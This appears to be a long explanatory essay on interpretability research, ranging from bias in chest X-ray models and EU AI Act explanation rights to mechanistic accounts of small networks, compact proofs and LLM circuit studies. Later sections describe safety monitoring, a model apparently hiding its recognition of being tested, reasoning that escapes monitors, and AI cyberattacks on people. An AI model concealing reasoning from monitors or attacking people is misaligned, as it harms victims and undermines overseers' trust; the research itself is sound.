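If a program can detect race in an X-ray and a doctor cannot, the doctor cannot tell from the image whether race affected the result. Gichoya and colleagues consider this an "enormous risk", because earlier research had found that programs treat groups differently. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* examined cases in which programs wrongly classified patients as healthy, which can leave people without treatment when they most need it. Black patients and women were among those affected more often. In a later study reported by Inside Precision Medicine, the models that were best at predicting demographics were also the worst at diagnosing some groups accurately.

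But a network that could learn to detect race does not necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to recognise diseases, froze it, and then tried to read race from its activations, with an AUC of only 0.64. They also cite work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found that differences in underdiagnosis tend to disappear after accounting for age, sex and which diseases patients have.

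Researchers can also measure bias without explaining it. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Each model scores an X-ray and reports a disease if the score passes a threshold, using the same threshold for everyone. Within each hospital, no model was significantly worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones for any racial group. But at one hospital, 107 of the models had significantly different false alarm rates between racial groups, with a typical gap of 12 per 100 X-rays without the disease. At the other, 54 models did, with a typical gap of six.

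A model can separate sick from healthy patients equally well in each group and still give one group higher scores overall. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking the threshold for each group before retraining the model, though they did not test whether this removes the gap. They found the same pattern when they replaced the trained image network with one that had random weights, so the problem can occur even if the network has not learned anything special about race.

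This check works because hospitals record race and researchers know to look for it. An explanation can point to a remedy that such a check would not reveal. For example, Lotter found that the X-ray view helps models detect race, and reduced a gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate threshold for each view.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with explanation mainly in two articles, both about "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires the companies that make these systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. These requirements are closer to asking for test results and usable outputs than for an explanation of how the network works.

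Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation relies on a high-risk system for a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. A program that reads X-rays is normally classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, rather than because of a listed use, so patients would not usually have this right.

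An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses on the list, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it probably has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

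Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, which is closer to Buijsman's proposal than to a full account of the network. The Act does not specify what an organisation should tell someone if the decision was based on a cue nobody has identified.

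## Small networks explained in full, and what the explanation proves

Nobody can fully explain how a network tells a patient's race from an X-ray, but researchers have almost fully explained some much smaller networks, such as one that adds two numbers and another that picks the largest of four. None of these is superhuman. They are useful because they show how much work a near-complete explanation takes, and whether it lets anyone prove how a network will behave.

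### Adding on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Seven hours after nine o'clock it is four o'clock, so 9 + 7 = 4 "modulo 12". In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, where 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on the answers to 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions.

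The network soon got all the training questions right but failed on new ones. Its accuracy on new questions rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump "grokking". Nobody had programmed the network with a method for adding, so Nanda and colleagues studied its weights to find out what it had learned.

They found that it places the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each number would be 30° further round than the one before, so 9 would be at 270° and 7 at 210°. The two angles add up to 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, and 4 is at 120°. The network does not hold the angles themselves. It holds their cosines and sines, which give the horizontal and vertical position of a point on the circle, and by Nanda and colleagues' account it combines them with two textbook formulas:

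cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 270° and 210°, these give −0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of the point at 120°. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. Here 4 scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side, scores −1, so the network outputs 4, the answer with the highest score.

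With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart. The best wrong answer scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, so a tiny inaccuracy could change the result. The network reduces this risk by using five circles at once. Adding 1 moves a number by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps, depending on the circle, where each step is 1/113 of a turn. Two answers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the best wrong answer only about 2.6.

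### How well the tests supported this account

Some of the evidence came from reading the weights. The weights that turn each number into activations consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and the later parts of the network make significant use of only five. The weights that produce the scores match ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies, with less than 0.55% left over. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 closely follow a formula that involves a single frequency.

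Better evidence came from changing the network. When the researchers replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, the network's loss (the error that training reduces) rose by only 3%, and its accuracy stayed the same. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply. Keeping only those five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the parts that the explanation leaves out were mostly noise.

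The account also revealed progress that testing the answers could not detect. The network had been building its method gradually while its test results were still very poor. Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network would have done with only its five final frequencies. This score began to improve after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before the accuracy on new questions jumped. But the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for, so they could not have used this measure to predict the jump.

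### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them take the midpoint between the two numbers' points instead of multiplying sines and cosines as the formulas require. For 9 and 7 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 240°, and doubling that angle gives 480°, the same sum as before. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm, because it divides the inside of the circle into slices, and called the earlier one the clock algorithm.

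The pizza algorithm has trouble adding numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 3 and 9 and of 4 and 10 are both the centre, although the sums are 12 and 2. Extra circles help, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others. When the researchers cut a pizza network down to one circle, it was right 32.8% of the time, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

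Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that both accounts identified what went into the middle layer and what came out, but not how the layer turned one into the other. In a pizza network, this layer has to double an angle. Yip and colleagues found that it does so by estimating the area under a curve, much as students do in introductory calculus. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle, and the areas add up to roughly the right value.

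Later work casts doubt on whether there were ever two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of networks by grouping all the neurons that share a frequency. They found the same midpoint pattern in the pizza networks and the supposed clock networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

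If this also holds for the network that adds modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues were right about the circles, the frequencies and the scores, but wrong about how the network combines the two numbers. Their tests would not have caught this error, because replacing a neuron with a formula shows only that the formula gives nearly the same values, and more than one mechanism can produce those values.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) also explained why a few circles are enough. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they showed that the number of circles (frequencies) a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Adding modulo a million should therefore take about three times as many circles as adding modulo 100.

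The most complete account, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), explains how an even simpler kind of network, with two layers, adds and how training teaches it to. Several frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one that happens to start out strongest and best aligned grows fastest and comes to dominate. Single neurons give noisy answers, but the errors cancel when the network sums those answers. However, *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, which appeared in October 2026, nearly four years after the first account, argues that earlier work had not fully explained why training should produce waves at all.

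Multiplication modulo 113 looked much harder to explain, because the networks seemed to use nearly every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how researchers had analyzed the networks. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of one fixed number modulo 113, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the paper reorders the numbers by exponent, only a few clear frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be adding on circles again. A network can therefore look incomprehensible only because people are describing it in the wrong terms, and this may also be true of the "alien" representations reported in chess networks.

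### Compact proofs

An explanation that passes every test researchers think of may still be wrong somewhere. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried the stricter standard of using the explanation to prove how accurate the network is.

Researchers trained 151 networks, each from a different random start, to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. With four numbers there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, so the check takes 17 seconds at a million inputs a second. With ten numbers there are 64¹⁰ inputs, and the check would take more than 36,000 years at the same speed.

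A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. These networks have one layer of attention, a mechanism that gives each input a weight. Raising a number by 1 makes its weight about 3.4 times as large, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight, and the network outputs whichever number does.

The researchers used this structure to avoid checking most inputs. They proved that if such a network is right on certain simple inputs, with no more than three different numbers, it must also be right on more complicated inputs built from the same numbers. This leaves roughly 64³, or 262,000, combinations to check. The proof for inputs of ten numbers takes only about six times as much computation as the proof for inputs of four.

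Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies in all. They measured how much each one leaves unexplained by counting the values that someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully. These are averages for four of the strategies:

| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
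| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Combinations of two numbers, with the attention weights reduced to their main pattern | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

Proofs that used more understanding were generally shorter, but they guaranteed less, and some of the most heavily simplified ones guaranteed almost nothing. The networks were equally accurate throughout. A guarantee of 70% for a network that is right 99.92% of the time means the explanation behind the proof is missing something. Among proofs of about the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher when the explanation was more faithful, meaning that the network's attention followed the simple pattern closely.

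This makes compact proofs a way to judge between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied them to networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had given conflicting accounts of such networks, and neither account led to a useful guarantee. A new account, which draws on both, yielded a proof of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The proof was useful for showing which account was more complete. It wasn't needed to measure accuracy, because it ran only three times as fast as checking all 14,400 possible inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can grade any explanation of a network's mechanism in this way, however they arrived at it.

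### Small errors that add up

No network matches its explanation exactly, and a proof has to allow for the differences. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which shifts the result up or down by 1 at random. Most of them cancel, and the total is typically around 10. But unless the proof shows why they cancel, it has to allow for the worst case, which is 100.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified the attention mechanism, which multiplies four tables of weights together. Replacing the final product with its main pattern caused only a small error. Simplifying each table separately takes less computation, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof gave no useful guarantee. They suspect that there is often no short explanation people could follow for why such errors don't build up.

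The network that adds by estimating areas has the same problem. Its rectangles miss the true area by 3% to 5%, but the best upper limits on this error that Yip and colleagues could prove without checking every input were 48% to 70%.

Gross and colleagues suggested giving up the worst case and estimating what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has been pursuing this idea. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks published in January 2026, shows how hard it is. One family of these networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list:

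| Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | What ARC understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | All of it |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less all of it |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 5 of the 16 neurons |

For the smallest network, ARC calculated from the weights alone that it should make about one mistake in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. For the largest, the researchers worked out what several neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. They understood the idea well enough to build a network by hand, with more neurons, that was right 99% of the time. But they could not calculate the trained network's accuracy from its weights, partly because they had no good way to handle the errors in their approximations. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such networks as remarkably challenging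 to interpret fully.

In May 2026 ARC reported progress on a different kind of network, wide MLPs with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. Their method starts with statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and works out how each layer changes them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it matched the precision of sampling with less computation, in some cases less than a hundredth as much.

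The advantage was greatest for rare events. This matters for safety, because finding a one-in-a-billion failure by sampling takes about a billion tries on average. But the result is an estimate, not a guarantee, and the networks had random weights. Training gives a network structure, and a flaw like KataGo's misjudgement of rings is part of that structure, so a method that works when errors behave like noise may miss it.

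ARC wants to automate this kind of calculation. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'", because a program might estimate how often a network fails without producing an account anyone can follow.

### Proving safety without an explanation

Some researchers hope to prove that an AI system is safe without explaining it first. Gross and colleagues cite one such proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in 2024 by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others. It calls for a mathematical model of the part of the world the system affects, an exact statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets this requirement, or at least is very unlikely to violate it. If an AI runs a chemical plant, for example, the requirement might be that the pressure in a tank never passes a certain limit. The proof would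 not have to explain why the AI opens one valve rather than another.

This is appealing for superhuman systems, whose decisions people may never be able to follow. It also fits the theorists' advice to explain only what matters.

Critics object that the properties people care about most are very hard to state exactly. "Name the largest of four numbers" fits on one line, but nobody knows how to write "do not deceive the user" or "do not harm anyone" in a form that a verifier could use. Medical diagnosis is not much easier. Proving that a program finds every tumour visible on an X-ray would require an exact definition of which patterns of pixels count as a tumour, and with that definition one would hardly need the program. Wu and colleagues give board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as examples of settings where the inputs and the goal do have formal definitions.

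The model of the world causes a similar difficulty. A proof about the chemical plant applies only to the plant as modelled, so if the model leaves out a corroded valve, the tank can burst without contradicting the proof. Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on models of bridges and aircraft, and that a proof at least makes the assumptions explicit so others can check them. This reply is good for a tank or a bridge, where engineers know most of the ways things go wrong, but much weaker for a system that talks to millions of people.

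Even an exact requirement can be too hard to verify. "KataGo wins from every position in which perfect play would win" is a precise statement about a superhuman program. The rings show that it is false, but nobody discovered this by trying to prove the statement. There are far too many positions to check one by one, and no known shortcut covers them all. According to Gross and colleagues, most earlier proofs about neural networks establish only that small changes to a particular input will not change the output. Such a proof can be made without explaining the network, but it would not have revealed a weakness in positions that nobody had thought to examine.

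The experiments with compact proofs are also evidence against being able to avoid explanation altogether. For the network that picks the largest number, checking every input required no understanding of the network, but every shorter proof relied on knowing something about its mechanism. This evidence comes from one simple task, and a program might find short proofs that no person would think of. But it suggests that for a large trained network, proving a property of all its behaviour may be about as hard as explaining the parts that produce that behaviour.

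Engineers can avoid this difficulty by proving something about a simpler program that checks the AI's outputs before they take effect. In the chemical plant, a few hundred lines of code could check each command and refuse any that would raise the pressure too far. The proof would cover the checking program and the model of the tank, so it would hold however opaque or superhuman the AI was. This works when a short program can recognise a bad output, as it can with pressure limits and with mathematical proofs, which can be checked line by line. It does not help with advice that sounds sensible but turns out to be harmful a year later.

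## Large language models: how much of them has been explained

The Alignment Research Center still cannot fully explain a network with 432 weights, and large language models (LLMs) have billions. But Chris Olah, one of the founders of interpretability research, thinks that over a certain range networks become easier to explain as they get better. If networks only became harder to explain as they grew, nobody could hope to explain an LLM.

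### Olah's curve

Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, described this conjecture after long discussions with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Olah draws it as a graph of models' interpretability against their capability. The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. In a linear regression, for example, each input has a single weight that sets how much it counts. The curve then drops, Olah thinks, because slightly more powerful models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations of them.

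As models get stronger still, their concepts become crisper and closer to ours, and the curve rises again. Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs, is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older, weaker network. He expects the curve to turn down for good around human level, because the models move on to concepts that are just as crisp but alien to people.

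Only the final drop concerns superhuman AI, and in 2019 it was a guess. If the guess is right, systems become harder to explain as they pass human level because their concepts are unfamiliar, rather than because of their size. Size worried Olah less than it worries the theorists of short explanations. He thought that with enough effort people could turn a network back into readable computer code that was faithful to the network, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Programmers can read whichever part of the kernel they need, though hardly anyone reads all of it.

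Hubinger adds that the final drop may only reflect the limits of an unaided human overseer. With an "amplified" overseer, such as a person working with AI assistants, interpretability might level off or keep rising. That could help people supervise a model, but an account that only the assistants can follow does not yet explain the model to a person.

### Testing the curve on image networks

Comparing networks requires deciding which parts to look at. A single neuron often seems to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a pattern across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap.

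Researchers separate the patterns by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. Training adjusts the list until the sum is close to the original activations. Researchers call these patterns features and hope that each one stands for a single concept.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used such features to compare six image networks. Two had learned from photographs with labels such as "traffic light". The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images, with or without captions, and serve as a basis for many different programs.

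The researchers took 559 photographs and, for each network, picked the three features that mattered most to its classification of each photograph. Participants saw nine other photographs that activated a feature strongly, maps of where it responded in them, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some participants then had to click on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. Others described the feature in words, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people:

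| Network | Learned from | Pointing score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Participants' confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (a smaller network) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

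All four foundation models scored worse than ViT-B, the network of the same size trained on labels, although they classify photographs more accurately. People also judged their own understanding poorly, feeling surest about DINOv2, which came last on both pointing and agreement.

Colin and colleagues mention the possibility that the foundation models have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. That would fit the last part of Olah's curve. A more ordinary explanation is that the DINO networks were trained without labels. Labels are human categories, so a network trained to reproduce them is likely to develop features people recognise.

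The paper concludes that interpretability and capability are unrelated, but six networks are too few to establish this. With a sample that small, a correlation must be larger than about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The researchers calculated nine correlations between measures of interpretability and measures of performance. None was significant, but seven were negative, and one reached −0.77. These results are as compatible with a moderate trade-off as with none.

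The share of the image that a feature responds to predicted the results much better. Features that respond to a small area, such as one part of an object, were easier to understand than features spread over the whole scene, with a correlation of 0.91 for pointing. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, is one of the most capable networks in the study and much easier to understand than DINOv2. So at least part of the gap seems to depend on how the networks are trained.

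The study also casts doubt on earlier comparisons, which had asked people which of two new images would activate a neuron. When Colin and colleagues replaced the helpful example images with nearly uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another, probably by ruling out the wrong image. After the researchers corrected for this, the network that had looked easier to interpret looked harder.

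### Neurons in language models

Nobody seems to have run a comparable test with people on language models of different strengths. The nearest evidence is the share of their neurons that have a recognisable function. In 2023 that share looked small. When Anthropic's researchers rated how interpretable neurons in a small language model were, on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

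Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now thinks the field drew the wrong lesson. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from China, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

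Cammarata works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. The percentage also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who had not watched the neuron develop might have counted two unrelated jobs.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) have since found supporting evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the Gospel of John. The two topics share the name "John", which the neuron makes the model more likely to write. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the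 cases they sampled.

If Cammarata is right, the first drop in Olah's curve needs a different explanation. The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. After changes to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The small ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for different kinds, but not the confused concepts that Olah had blamed for the drop. The middle of the curve may therefore have come from faults in early designs that engineers later fixed for other reasons.

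However, being able to read individual neurons does not make the explanation of a model short. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call neurons sparse and concisely describable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of a model that were in use, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%.

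inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous forum post, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. So the parts of a bigger model may be at least as easy to name, while a full account of any one prediction gets longer.

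These studies measure models by size and don't compare them with people, so they cannot show whether the curve turns down at human level. Plausible descriptions are also easy to produce. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis detected brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested so many points in the brain that some passed by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that change a network's activations can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty.

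### From Dallas to Austin

Explaining a model requires showing how its features or neurons produce an answer, not just listing them. The best-known attempt to do this for a commercial model is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers built a "replacement model" that replaced the original neurons with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final output. A graph shows the features as points and their influences as arrows. They deleted the weak connections and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

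In one case the model correctly completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that it had worked out the answer in two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to activate features that make the model write "Austin". The graph also showed a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which the model might have memorised from a similar sentence in training.

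The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in the original:

| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gives answers that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

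The California features came from a similar sentence about Oakland. The third result is the most convincing, because the model would not have switched to the capital of California if it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

An explanation of this kind can make prediction possible. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before it had written any of the second. Someone watching these features could have guessed the last word. The researchers found such planning in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model did not plan or the researchers did not detect it with their features.

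The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they describe only a small fraction of the mechanism. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original's activations exactly, and the graph fills the gaps with "error" points that nobody can interpret. The researchers also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another, without explaining them.

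People can easily name the capital of Texas or write a couplet. Much of what researchers cannot explain in an LLM is how it does other things people can do, including most of how it produces an ordinary sentence. So the difficulty does not come from the model outperforming people at these tasks. The endgame table, by contrast, outplays everyone, yet people know exactly how it works.

### Changing the aim

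In 2025 Amodei argued that AI companies urgently needed interpretability, because nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another when it summarises a document. He hoped to have, by 2027, something like a medical scan that could reliably find most of a model's problems. Such a scan would not require a complete explanation of the model, but many researchers expected to develop it by working towards one.

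Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering first. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved to problems on which it could make measurable progress. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had earlier worked out how a small network adds modulo 113, one of the most complete explanations anyone had produced. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's study of whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised that it was being tested, in which adding a chosen direction to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

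Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging explanations by whether they lead someone to a better decision about something other than interpretability. By this standard, much of the field has done poorly. In one comparison they cite, better prompts or a little more training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Even at a workshop devoted to useful interpretability, 21.8% of submissions drew a complaint from at least one reviewer about a lack of practical use. Orgad and colleagues count the study that taught chess concepts to grandmasters as a success.

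Their standard resembles Michie's ultra-strong criterion in that both depend on what people can do with an explanation, but theirs is easier to meet without understanding. An engineer who finds that a direction makes a model more cautious can use it without knowing what it represents, much as doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully knowing how it works.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift a year after Google DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a network has proved difficult, but translating its activations into words is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations in the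 monitors it runs on its models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Lindsey gives urgency as one reason for the change. People have mostly monitored models by reading what they write, including their written reasoning before answering. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so readers may miss more of it. People investigating incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers, also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and they cannot wait for a theory of the whole network.

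Two leading teams have thus stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal. This is good evidence that a complete explanation would be expensive and slow to produce. It is little evidence that one is impossible, because both teams changed course while the tools were improving, and did so partly because less complete work had become more useful.

### Putting activations into words

One method of translation is the natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) make two copies of the model they want to study. They train the first to turn an activation, a long list of numbers, into a written description, and the second to turn that description back into an activation without seeing the original. Both copies get a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation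 is to the original. Leaving something important out of the description should make the rebuilt activation less accurate, so training encourages the first copy to include it.

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers used these descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They confirmed their case studies with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the problem.

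The descriptions are convenient to read, but training doesn't directly reward them for being faithful or understandable. A good reconstruction proves that the second copy can recover the activation from the text, but a person reading the same text may not learn the same thing, because the second copy might rely on word choices that a person would not notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is reassuring about the average description but doesn't show that any particular one is reliable.

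The method also assumes that words can express what is in the activation. Some of it will always be lost, which may be only unimportant detail but could also include concepts for which there are no words.

### Xeno-interpretability

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying such concepts directly. It defines a "xeno-representation" as a distinction that a model represents and uses, but for which people have no adequate concept. Olah expected this kind of thing beyond human level.

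A xeno-representation would remain obscure even after researchers had found it. This distinguishes it from two weaker kinds of strangeness. A system can have an idea that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they see it, as with AlphaGo's Move 37. It can also have goals that differ from ours but that we could easily describe.

The proposal depends on a distinction between identifying a representation and interpreting it. Suppose researchers find a pattern in a model's activations that reliably appears in certain situations, and suppressing it always changes the model's answers. They can record when the pattern occurs and predict its effects without being able to say what those situations have in common. Pierucci and colleagues think scientists can label such a pattern and study it even if nobody ever understands it.

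Most current methods would miss it, because they start from concepts people already have. The closest things to candidates so far are the directions from the grandmaster study. Chess players could learn from them, but nobody could define them well, though someone may still find a better description.

The paper also argues that a model could make far more distinctions than humans could describe. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle number them all 1, 2, 3 and so on. If activations could take any value on a continuous scale, the ways of dividing up the possible states would be too many to number like this, so most would have no description.

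This argument, like the counting argument about incompressible decisions, does not show that any trained model uses an indescribable distinction. A real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so the weights that compute a distinction are a finite description of it. If a person cannot use that description, the problem is again its length. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether models use xeno-representations is an empirical question.

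It will be hard to show that a model uses a pattern for which people have no adequate concept, because failing to find a concept does not prove that people cannot have it. The networks that multiply modulo 113 looked incomprehensible until somebody put the numbers in a different order. The neuron that adds "John" seemed to have two unrelated jobs until somebody looked at its output. Researchers may call a pattern alien for years before they understand it. Such a pattern would support the claim that superhuman AI cannot be explained only if people could not learn an adequate concept for it. Lacking the concept now is not enough, because people lack many concepts until someone teaches them.

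The first condition alone is still a serious safety concern. Monitors look for things that people can name, such as deception or harmful intent, so they could miss an unnamed distinction that affects a model's behaviour. Researchers could watch for such a distinction without fully understanding it, as doctors do with some blood markers, but they would first have to see some bad outcomes and link it to them.

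### New words and patient teachers

If people lack a concept, they could try to learn it. According to Hubinger, Olah has long been interested in "microscope AI". People would train a system to make predictions rather than to act in the world, look inside it to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves. Olah thought such systems were unlikely to compete with ones that act, and did not rely on the idea.

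Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the grandmaster study, has worked on two less ambitious proposals. The first, made with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), is to invent words for human concepts that a model lacks and for a model's concepts that people lack. A good new word should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to say something precise. To demonstrate this, the researchers taught a model one word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied.

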